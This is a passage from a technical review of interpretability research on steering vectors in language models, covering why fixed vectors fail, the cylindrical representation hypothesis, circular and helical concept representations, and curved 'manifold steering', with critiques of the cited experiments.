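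The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), which extends this work, attributes the failures to behaviours whose representation is often non-linear, so that a single vector approximates them badly. Overlap along the steering vector is not enough to establish non-linearity. The thesis illustrates how two clouds of activations can overlap along the line between their means and still be easy to separate with a different straight cut, for instance when both clouds are long, thin and tilted. A linear probe would then read the behaviour well, but its direction would not necessarily steer well, since reading and steering directions are different objects.

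In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found no relation between the separation of a behaviour's positive and negative examples and how well steering towards it worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the free-form answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between separation and average score was −0.045 (p = 0.76).

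Bas and Novak measured something different from Braun and colleagues, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Bas and Novak used a raw difference, described in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, and did not divide it by the spread within each class. Two classes can have distant means and still overlap heavily. They also measured success by the trait score under steering, not by the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour that the model already showed would count as a success. With 50 behaviours, a correlation of −0.045 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

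They also found that the raw difference shrank as they added training examples, while steering got better, which suggests why a raw difference predicts so little. The average of a few noisy differences is longer than the true difference because part of its length is noise, and more examples reduce that noise. When choosing between behaviours to steer, it is worth computing d′ and the agreement between examples as warnings, but they do not replace the test on held-out inputs.

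### Prompting and other simple baselines

Bas and Novak also gave the same model a plain instruction to take on each persona or trait. Its average scores were close to those of steering for dispositions and far ahead for identities:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
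| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can change how a model speaks but cannot supply knowledge that is not already active in the context, such as the details of a scientist's life. However, they intervened only at layer 15 and note that other layers might suit other behaviours.

Steered answers scored 44 for relevance, against 79 and 82 for the two prompted models, and 49 for coherence, against about 88. On personality traits, steering raised the trait score by three points, but it roughly halved the relevance of answers overall. The relevance and coherence scores are averages over all trials, and both fell steadily as the steering strength increased, so a better choice of strength would probably reduce them less.

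The main result of *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, is that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break an activation down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. The ranking of methods therefore depended on how carefully the features were chosen. A comparison between a new geometric method and a plain steering vector is open to the same doubt if only the new method's settings were tuned.

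### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that some failures are unavoidable, even when a vector passes the controls and its training examples agree. The paper keeps the assumption that concepts are fixed directions but drops the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as in superposition, some of those directions must overlap.

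Take an input with activation h, and let h_c be the activation for a fluent answer to the same prompt that also expresses the target concept c. The difference between them is a mixture of concepts:

t = h_c − h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of concept i and xᵢ is how much that concept changes. If an answer to a cookery question includes C++ code, its formatting and tone will also differ from those of an ordinary answer, and t contains those changes too.

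The direction of t is the axis for that input, and moving along it leads straight to the desired answer. Each concept's contribution to t has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must add up to zero because t lies along the axis. For example, t = (4, 0) might be the sum of (3, 2) from the target concept and (1, −2) from the other concepts, whose perpendicular part of −2 cancels the target concept's 2.

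A steering vector averaged over many inputs rarely points exactly along any one input's axis. Its deviation from that axis can lean in any of thousands of perpendicular directions. Gao and colleagues summarize these directions with two, which together span the normal plane. One is the perpendicular part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction in which the perpendicular parts of the other concepts vary. The position along the axis, the size of the deviation and its angle in the plane are cylindrical coordinates, which give the hypothesis its name.

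Whether the deviation helps depends on its direction around the axis. If the deviation contains more of the target concept than of all the others combined, it lies in a sensitive sector and the concept appears at a low steering strength. Otherwise the concept appears only at a high strength or not at all. Two steering vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have opposite results because they lean to different sides of it.

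Gao and colleagues claim that one can infer the size of the deviation but not the sector. With u as the unit vector along t, the size of the deviation of a steering vector v is

√( |v|² − (v·u)² )

This formula needs only v and t. But obtaining t requires an activation from an input that already elicits the concept, which Gao and colleagues got by adding an instruction to the prompt. Someone who has such an activation for every input has little need for a fixed vector. The formula also measures the deviation in all perpendicular directions together, not just the two in the normal plane, so the measured deviation can grow without any change inside the plane.

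With more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures xᵢ can add up to the same t. The sector depends on the mixture, so t and v alone don't determine it. Their proof fixes t and v and uses two mixtures, one in which the other concepts outweigh the target in the plane and one in which they don't.

This proof seems to have a gap. The perpendicular parts have to cancel, so the other concepts together always contribute exactly the opposite of the target's part. In the example above, the target contributes 2 in the perpendicular direction and the others contribute −2. A steering vector that leans one unit in that direction scores 2 on the target and −2 on the others, and swapping in a different set of other concepts doesn't change the −2. (This assumes the angles in the proof are those of the concepts' own perpendicular parts, which is the natural reading.) The sector then depends only on the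 target concept's direction relative to the axis. If that direction is unknown, as it may well be, t and v alone still don't determine the sector. But anyone with a good estimate of the direction could predict the sector, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Gao and colleagues draw.

### Tests on 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues took 100 concepts about text, code and mathematics from AxBench and built a steering vector for each one from 100 pairs of examples. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat, with a check on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A larger Llama model labelled each steered answer as normal, showing the concept, or corrupted. Its labels matched a human judge's on 94 per cent of 102 answers.

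They first searched for the cylinder. For a single input, they adjusted a steering vector until it made a chosen target sentence more likely, and repeated this for 20 limits on the vector's length. They used the main direction among the 20 results as the axis and the next two as the normal plane. Across 2,451 such searches in Gemma, these three directions explained 95 per cent of the variance, and the axis alone explained 79 per cent. These percentages are partly a result of the setup, because every search began from a rescaled copy of the same vector t, so the starting points all lie on one line.

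They then measured how the loss, which is low when the target sentence is likely, changed across the cylinder. Its average varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 between angles in the plane, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 on a cylinder with random directions. The angle matters more than chance would suggest, but its effect is about a twelfth that of moving along the axis. Averaging may hide some of the angle's effect if sectors point in different directions for different inputs. A stricter control would keep the real axis and randomize only the plane, since a random axis is unlikely to show much effect of any kind.

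Next they gradually removed the deviation from ordinary steering vectors. With the deviation in place, both the concept and corrupted text appeared at lower steering strengths. Removing it entirely gave the most stable output. This is their most useful practical result, and it suggests that the deviation is not just noise. However, removing the deviation also shortens the vector. A comparison with a random deviation of the same size would show whether its direction matters or only its length.

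They also derive a formula in which steerability is proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis, and m and n are positive. When they varied the exponents, the correlation between predicted and measured steerability rose to a single peak, which they take as support for the formula. But the formula gives zero at θ = 0, so a vector pointing exactly along the axis should not steer at all. This conflicts with their statement that pushing along the axis is enough to produce the concept.

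The last test checks whether t determines the sector. If it did, two inputs with similar t should respond to the same vector at similar strengths. Gao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.034 in Gemma and 0.019 in Qwen, neither significant. This fits their hypothesis, but the same result would appear if the strength at which a concept first shows up were a noisy measure, or if the differences for one concept were so alike that there was little variation to correlate. Gao and colleagues call the hypothesis a conceptual framework, not a directly verifiable property of models.

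### Overlap, a poor vector or a curve

Even if some overlap is unavoidable, it may be far too small to cause these failures. The Welch bound, a standard result, implies that among 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of magnitude 0.011 or more. Small overlaps can add up over many concepts, but Gao and colleagues don't estimate the total. Related concepts can overlap much more, as capitalization and language do in Llama 2, but this is due to their meanings and not to a shortage of dimensions. The counting argument shows that perfect separation is impossible, but it doesn't establish whether overlap turns a third of the inputs the wrong way.

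The simplest alternative explanation is that the vector was badly estimated. Random variation in the training examples is unlikely to be the cause, at least in the experiments of Braun and colleagues. Vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99 with one another, so more data of the same kind would hardly have changed them. Systematic error is still possible, because vectors for the same behaviour built from different types of prompt had cosines as low as 0.07. Much of what such a vector contains must therefore come from the prompt. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that vectors built from right and wrong answers do not carry the intended concept at all, and that which answer gains most from steering depends on how the model already groups the answers.

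Third, the representation may be curved, so the required step changes direction from one input to the next, as it does for the days of the week, which are arranged in a loop.

A useful first measurement is the cosine between the steering vector and t for each test input. If it is negative on the anti-steered inputs, the vector points the wrong way for them, which a poor vector or a curve could explain. If the cosine is high and the gap still falls, the cause is how the later layers process the rest of the vector. This could be due to overlap or, as Azizi and colleagues propose, a few very sensitive directions that work against the intended effect.

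After that, the explanations differ in which inputs should fail and in what should help:

| Explanation | Inputs that should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor vector | Those that differ in some feature of the prompt, such as the answer letter | One better vector for all inputs |
| Overlap | Those where a particular other concept interferes | Removing that concept's direction from the vector |
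| Curve | Those on one stretch of the curve | A different vector for each stretch |

To test for a poor vector, one can train a single vector directly to raise the gap on as many training inputs as possible, then count the reversals on held-out inputs. If few remain, neither overlap nor curvature is needed to explain the original failures. To test for overlap, one can use the design in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), which removes from one behaviour's vector its projection onto another's. The natural control would be to remove a component of the same size along a random direction. If curvature causes the failures, inputs with similar t should fail together. The near-zero correlations that Gao and colleagues found count somewhat against curvature for their concepts, with the same reservations about noise.

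None of these studies ran all three tests on the same inputs. For multiple-choice questions, systematic error currently has the most direct support, because Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer letter and to whether the answer was Yes or No. If steering backfires on such questions, it makes sense to split the results by answer format before looking for a curve.

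## Testing whether a concept lies on a line or a curve

If a fixed steering vector works for some values of a concept and backfires for others, the concept may lie on a curve. The usual training data can't show whether it does, because a difference-in-means vector comes from two groups of activations, and a straight line can always be drawn through two averages. Detecting a bend requires at least three values of the concept in a known order, and preferably many more.

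### From activations to a shape

The first step is to write prompts that differ only in the value of the concept and record the activation at the same token and layer in each. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", writing each one once for every day of the week. Averaging the activations for each day gives seven points, called centroids. Each day appears in the same 20 sentences, so the differences between centroids come mostly from the day.

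The next step is to reduce the number of dimensions, usually by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the centroids vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Seven centroids span at most six dimensions, so six components preserve all the variation among them, but a plot shows only two or three.

The next step is to compare the distance along the fitted curve with the straight-line distance. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart.

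| Days apart | Angle | Along the circle | Straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 103° | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 3 (Monday to Thursday) | 154° | 2.69 | 1.95 | 1.38 |

If the days lay on a straight line, every ratio would be 1. The two distances differ by only 3 per cent for neighbouring days, so a test on close values will miss the bend. The difference is large between Monday and Thursday, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation of any day.

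A "next day" vector learned on Monday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday (the cosine, as calculated earlier, is −0.90). Adding it to Thursday gives a point 18 degrees back towards Wednesday and 1.76 from the centre, well outside the circle. Averaging the steps from all seven days doesn't help, because they lead once around the circle and so average to exactly zero.

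The last step is to intervene by moving an activation from one value's position on the fitted shape to another's and checking whether the output changes accordingly. This check is needed because the shape could be a by-product that later layers do not use.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations without specifying the shape in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders or used existing ones, then grouped features that point in similar directions. Three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 contained points arranged in order around a circle, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century.

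They then asked models 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. To test whether the models used the circle, they trained a linear probe to map the top five principal components of the activations at the day or month token onto a circle. They replaced the activation's position on that circle with another day's position, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having the circle isn't enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

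A model that can add months correctly may not use a circle to do it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the intermediate result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from the months question into an ordinary sum produced the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month. The model combined the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared at the final token only around layers 22 to 25.

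The two results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the day used in the calculation, and any representation that stores the day would pass that test, whether or not its points form a circle. Swapping one centroid for another shows that later layers read the place where the concept is stored, but it doesn't show that they use the curve between the centroids.

A circle lies in a plane, so the circles are consistent with the subspace version of the linear representation hypothesis, but not with the version that gives each feature one fixed vector. Engels and colleagues accept this and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. By their definition, a feature needs several dimensions if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A position on a map might split into latitude and longitude, but the two coordinates of a circle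 constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, if the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0. Six dimensions can hold any seven points, so even the subspace version barely constrains seven centroids unless the subspace is small.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, compared several candidate shapes for the same activations, which is a more demanding test. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B sums a + b with numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a as a weighted combination of

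a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term traces a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle once every T steps, and a line combined with a circle is a helix. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 7 and 17 are at the same point, while 7 and 12 are on opposite sides.

For the test, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted one for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer to a + b, and took the best layer for each fit:

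| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial is also a curve and has as many terms as the helix, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why the helix did better. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect.

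But the helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks: whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. On multiplication, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65. So a shape that works well for addition can leave out information that the model uses for other tasks. A curve fitted to two-digit numbers also can't simply be extended to three digits in GPT-J, because the largest principal component jumps at 100.

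### A curve that a linear probe reads almost perfectly

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model must track how many characters it has used since the last line break. A linear probe accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance in this count (R² = 0.985). This result does not establish that the count lies on a straight line, because a linear probe can also predict a count accurately from points on a curve.

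When the activations for each count from 1 to 150 are averaged, the centroids form a twisting curve, with six dimensions holding 95 per cent of the variance. A probe can still read the count from such a curve. On a simple helix, for example, height along the axis rises steadily with the count, so a probe that points along the axis reads the count well even though the path winds around it. But pushing an activation in the probe's direction would take it off the curve.

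The winding curve keeps neighbouring counts apart while all activations stay about the same length. A straight line would have to be very long to hold 150 counts spaced far enough apart to stand out from the noise, and the activations for high counts would be much larger than the others. The curve also lets the model compare two quantities by rotation, which needs at least two dimensions. The width of the line of text has its own curve, and one attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This rotation raises the largest cosines between counts and widths from about 0.25 to nearly 1, and the head responds when the end of the line of text is near.

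Removing the dimensions that hold the curve hurt the model's predictions a lot only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also took a prompt that had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for the true count, and added the average for another count. Making this substitution within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Together with the rotation, these results are better evidence than the weekday experiments that a model uses a curve's shape, because they also show how the model uses it.

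### Why continuous concepts bend

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) assume that the direction representing a concept's value changes gradually as the value does, and that no two values share a direction. Under these assumptions, the representation has the same topology as the concept, so a timeline is represented by an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, and a cycle by a loop.

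This doesn't determine how much the curve bends, but bending lets later layers compute more functions of a value linearly. If a value z is represented on a straight line, a linear function can compute only a + bz. If the curve has coordinates z and z², a linear function can also compute 1 − z², which is highest for values in the middle.

The second assumption is that, for two nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine between their unit vectors is about 1 − cd², where c is a positive constant. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − cosine), so these two are about √(2c)·d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve winds, but straight-line distance may not be.

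Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. The years fell along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them were not proportional to the number of years. The distances instead fit a scale of log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, one year at the end of the century takes up almost six times as much of the curve as one year at the start, so equal steps along the curve would not change the date by equal amounts. They adopted this scale after the linear one had failed, so it should be checked on another model. The method is fragile, because one false link between distant parts of the curve can ruin the estimate, and they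 often had to remove such links by hand.

In 2026 several researchers traced the shapes back to patterns in ordinary text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the number of months between them. Simple word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in the table of values

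Mᵢⱼ ≈ log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) )

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together and Pᵢ is how often word i occurs. If Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance around a cycle, those patterns are sine and cosine waves. A month at angle θ in the year then has the coordinates

a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …

The first pair traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues find that the values of M for months fall off roughly exponentially with distance. For a cycle with many values, their formula is then

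aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ sets how slowly the values fall off. Whatever σ is, a₂ is more than half of a₁, so the loop never lies flat. This fits an observation by Modell and colleagues that the day and month circles in Mistral 7B weave through a third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plots hide. Concepts that don't wrap around, such as historical years, give open curves with ripples.

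The shape depends on more than how often the months co-occur with each other. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months, the geometry remained in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also varies with the time of year. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to derive a sphere that earlier work had found for celestial objects in language models.

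The proofs apply to word embeddings. The evidence that the theory extends to large language models is that their representations have the predicted shapes. The theory also explains how a model can represent the months as a circle and still add in base 10. If word statistics alone can produce the circle, its presence doesn't imply that the model computes with it.

### How the method can produce a curve

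A smooth curve in a PCA plot may only mean that neighbouring values have similar activations. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with 150 artificial vectors arranged in a ring, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. After they reduced the vectors to five dimensions, the similarity between vectors oscillated with distance around the ring, falling below zero and rising again. PCA would also produce smooth waves from a random walk in many dimensions with a steady pull towards a centre, because the similarity between two points on the walk falls exponentially with the number of steps between them.

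Measuring distances before the reduction therefore helps, as does reporting how much of the variance the plotted components explain. But distances in the full space can also be misleading, because they reflect everything else that varies with the concept. For text embeddings, Modell and colleagues usually had to project onto a few components before distances matched the concept, and the components they dropped often contained clear structure.

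Having few centroids is a second source of false curves. Suppose the seven days had no order at all and every pair of centroids were equally far apart. One could still draw a smooth closed curve through them in calendar order. The route from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday would be three times as long as the straight line, a higher ratio than on the circle. A better check is how the straight-line distance grows between days that are one, two and three apart:

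| Arrangement | One apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Circle of radius 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| No order | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the shortest closed route through the seven centroids. Of the 360 possible routes, the shortest followed calendar order for every ring they fitted. The order is therefore unlikely to be accidental, but this check doesn't test the space between the days.

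Normalization can also bend a straight line. Modell and colleagues rescaled every vector to length one before PCA, which puts all points on a sphere. The points (1, t), with t running from −3 to 3, lie on a line, but after rescaling they form an arc of 143 degrees with a ratio of 1.32, almost as high as for Monday and Thursday. A rescaled line always covers less than half a circle, so rescaling can't explain the closed loop of weekdays, but it could explain a gentle arc. Steering vectors are added to activations that haven't been rescaled, so the distances before normalization are what matter for steering.

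### Seven points or a continuous ring

A fitted curve passes through many points that no prompt produced. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between the weekdays represent anything in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the day token's activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured how the output distribution and later activations responded. Both changed in a staircase pattern, little near each day and quickly between days. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, the response was smoother. Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes at that depth, but late activations translate fairly directly into logits, so those changes are weaker evidence that the points between days represent anything.

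Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the positions between two days might represent time of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. They found such shifts too, but the largest with explicit clock times was 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also moved the activation up to halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the ring, along the difference between activations for late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

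Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly moved activations inwards from one of the two days towards the centre of the ring, rather than along it into the gaps between days. Ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. Its activations for each day were widely scattered, but mostly because of shifts that moved all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted these shifts, seven clusters remained.

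For weekdays, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. One can turn Monday into Thursday by adding the difference between their centroids. Each pair of days needs its own vector, but the intervention doesn't have to follow a curve. The result may not hold for concepts with real intermediate values, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later work. They also note that the names of the days contribute to the staircase. When they excluded these tokens from the output, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

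### Honesty, tone and other behaviours

Most people who steer models want to change behaviour, but the well-studied curves represent other kinds of concepts. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists truthfulness, honesty, sentiment, refusal and sycophancy among the concepts for which researchers have reported linear representations. The circles, spirals and similar shapes in the same list represent days, months, numbers, token positions and the periodic table.

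That is weaker evidence for straight lines than it seems. Many of these studies rely on probes or on successful steering, but a linear probe can also do very well on a curve, as it does for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Studies that compare only honest with dishonest answers have just two centroids, so they couldn't have detected a curve. Emotions may lie on a curve. Modell's *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) cites a paper on "circular emotion geometry", which would match a common psychological model that arranges emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. But Modell and colleagues warn that their tests need a prior idea of how far apart a concept's values are, which is hard to supply for emotions.

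One could test a trait such as formality by collecting texts at ten rated levels and computing the centroid of the activations at each level. People's ratings are unlikely to be evenly spaced, so the order of the centroids would be more informative than the exact distances between them. The texts should also match in topic and length, since a change in either along the scale could produce a curve even if formality itself lies on a line.

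## Steering along a curved path

When the activations for a concept lie on a curve, steering in a straight line from one value to another passes through points that ordinary prompts don't produce. Steering can instead move the activation along the curve. This requires a formula for the curve, a rule for finding an activation's position on it, and a way to turn a new position back into an activation with thousands of dimensions.

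### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues call their version manifold steering. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer to get a centroid for that answer. Questions about two days after Monday and three days after Sunday both count towards the centroid for Wednesday, so the curve describes the answer rather than the day named in the question.

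Next they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, exactly through every centroid. To position each centroid along the spline, they used the known order for letters and ages, and the angle around the loop in the first two components for days and months. They also had to specify in advance that days and months form a closed loop while letters and ages have two ends.

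A second curve describes the model's outputs. For each weekday prompt they recorded the probability of each of the seven days and put all remaining probability into a class called "other". They averaged these eight numbers over prompts with the same answer, then took square roots. Because probabilities sum to one, the squares of the new numbers sum to one, and every output becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. Straight-line distance between two such points gives the Hellinger distance:

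d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With two options, moving 0.1 of probability covers a distance of 0.23 if the model starts certain of one option, but only 0.07 if it starts from an even split. The outputs for the days of the week also form a loop, because a model that answers Friday gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

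Wurgaft and colleagues then asked whether distances along the output curve match distances between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line. The correlations were:

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, but the correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose we scattered 91 random points, one for each age, in a space with many dimensions and joined them in order of age. The gaps between neighbours would all be about equal, so the distance along the line between two points would be roughly proportional to the difference in age. Distances along the line through a second random set would correlate with these at nearly 1, although neither set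 has any shape. Straight-line distances between the random points would all be about the same and would not correlate across the two sets. A high value in the first column therefore mainly shows that the steps along both curves are fairly even, and steering the model is a better test of whether the curves share a geometry.

### What happens between the two ends

To steer from one value to another, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation at layer 28 with a point on a path between the two centroids h₀ and h₁. As t runs from 0 to 1, the two paths are:

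straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two centroids on the curve, and s is the spline that turns a position into an activation. They sampled 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. On straight paths it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any value of the concept. They report the same pattern for positions on a grid that the model had learned from its prompt.

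The softmax can explain part of this jump. If we steer at the last layer, each logit is a linear function of the activation (ignoring the final rescaling). Suppose the correct day has a logit of 10, its two neighbours have 5, and the other days have 4. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, each logit is the average of its values at the two ends. Monday and Thursday have 7, while Tuesday and Wednesday have 4.5, so most of the probability goes to Monday and Thursday. If the logits instead fell more gradually with distance from the correct day, as 10, 9, 6 and 1, the halfway values would be 5.5 for Monday and Thursday and 7.5 for the days between them, so a straight path would pass through the middle days too. Layer 28 is four layers from the end, so this arithmetic is only approximate there, but it suggests that straight paths skip the middle days when the model's answers are sharply peaked.

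To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues define an energy that is low when the outputs stay close to the output curve. For the output p at each point of the path, they find the nearest output q on the curve and compute −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. The energy is the sum over the 50 points:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
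| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight path has about 2.8 times as much energy as the curved one, but even the straight path has little energy for weekdays. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday adds about 0.35 if the nearest natural output is a confident "Monday". All 50 points on the straight weekday path together add less than three such outputs would, so most of its outputs were close to natural ones. For ages, the straight path averages 0.27 per point and the curved path 0.10, so the straight path strays much further here, and the curved path also departs noticeably from the model's ordinary outputs.

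The energy also doesn't measure whether the values come in order. A path that stayed at "Monday" and jumped to "Thursday" between two of the 50 points would have an energy close to zero, because every output along it would be natural. The evidence for orderly transitions comes from the plotted probabilities.

The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they change. The straight method replaced all of it, while the curved one changed only its 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the difference in energy could come from keeping the rest. Testing a straight path within the same 64 components would separate this effect from that of the path's shape. Neither method is quite what most people mean by steering, which is adding a vector to the activation and keeping whatever else it contains.

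### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points along a path on the output curve and searched for activations whose outputs matched those points as closely as possible. The search started from the straight line between the two centroids and could change only the first 32 principal components. If the activation curve matters to the model's outputs, the search should end near that curve, even though the target contains no information about activations.

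The recovered path moved towards the activation curve. R² measures the fit and is 1 when the path lies exactly on the curve. For weekdays, the recovered path had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The corresponding values were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

For every task except weekdays, the search also included a small penalty on activations whose length differed from a steady progression between the lengths at the two ends. Wurgaft and colleagues added it to keep the search from taking a shortcut through very long activations. The penalty may have helped to produce the curve, because the middle of a straight line between two points on a circle is closer to the centre than its ends, and keeping the length constant pushes the path outwards. The weekday result doesn't have this problem because its search used no penalty.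 The need for a penalty also indicates that activations far from the curve can produce nearly the same outputs, so natural outputs don't guarantee natural activations. This is expected when thousands of numbers determine eight probabilities.

The match was closer in the small video model of a car in a valley. The average distance from the activation curve was 2.22 for the straight line and 0.29 for the recovered path. But the "output" in this experiment was a set of probabilities calculated from the activation's distance to points on the fitted curve. Matching those probabilities more or less requires returning to the curve, so the result adds little. The blurred pictures that the video model produced on the straight path are more informative because they are real outputs.

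### Three ways to measure length

These procedures can all be described as geodesics, or shortest paths, under different metrics, of which Wurgaft and colleagues propose three.

In the flat metric, the matrix G that sets the length of a step is the identity, so the steering path is a straight line, as in linear steering.

The density metric depends on how common an activation is:

G(h) = I / (a e^(−E(h)) + b)

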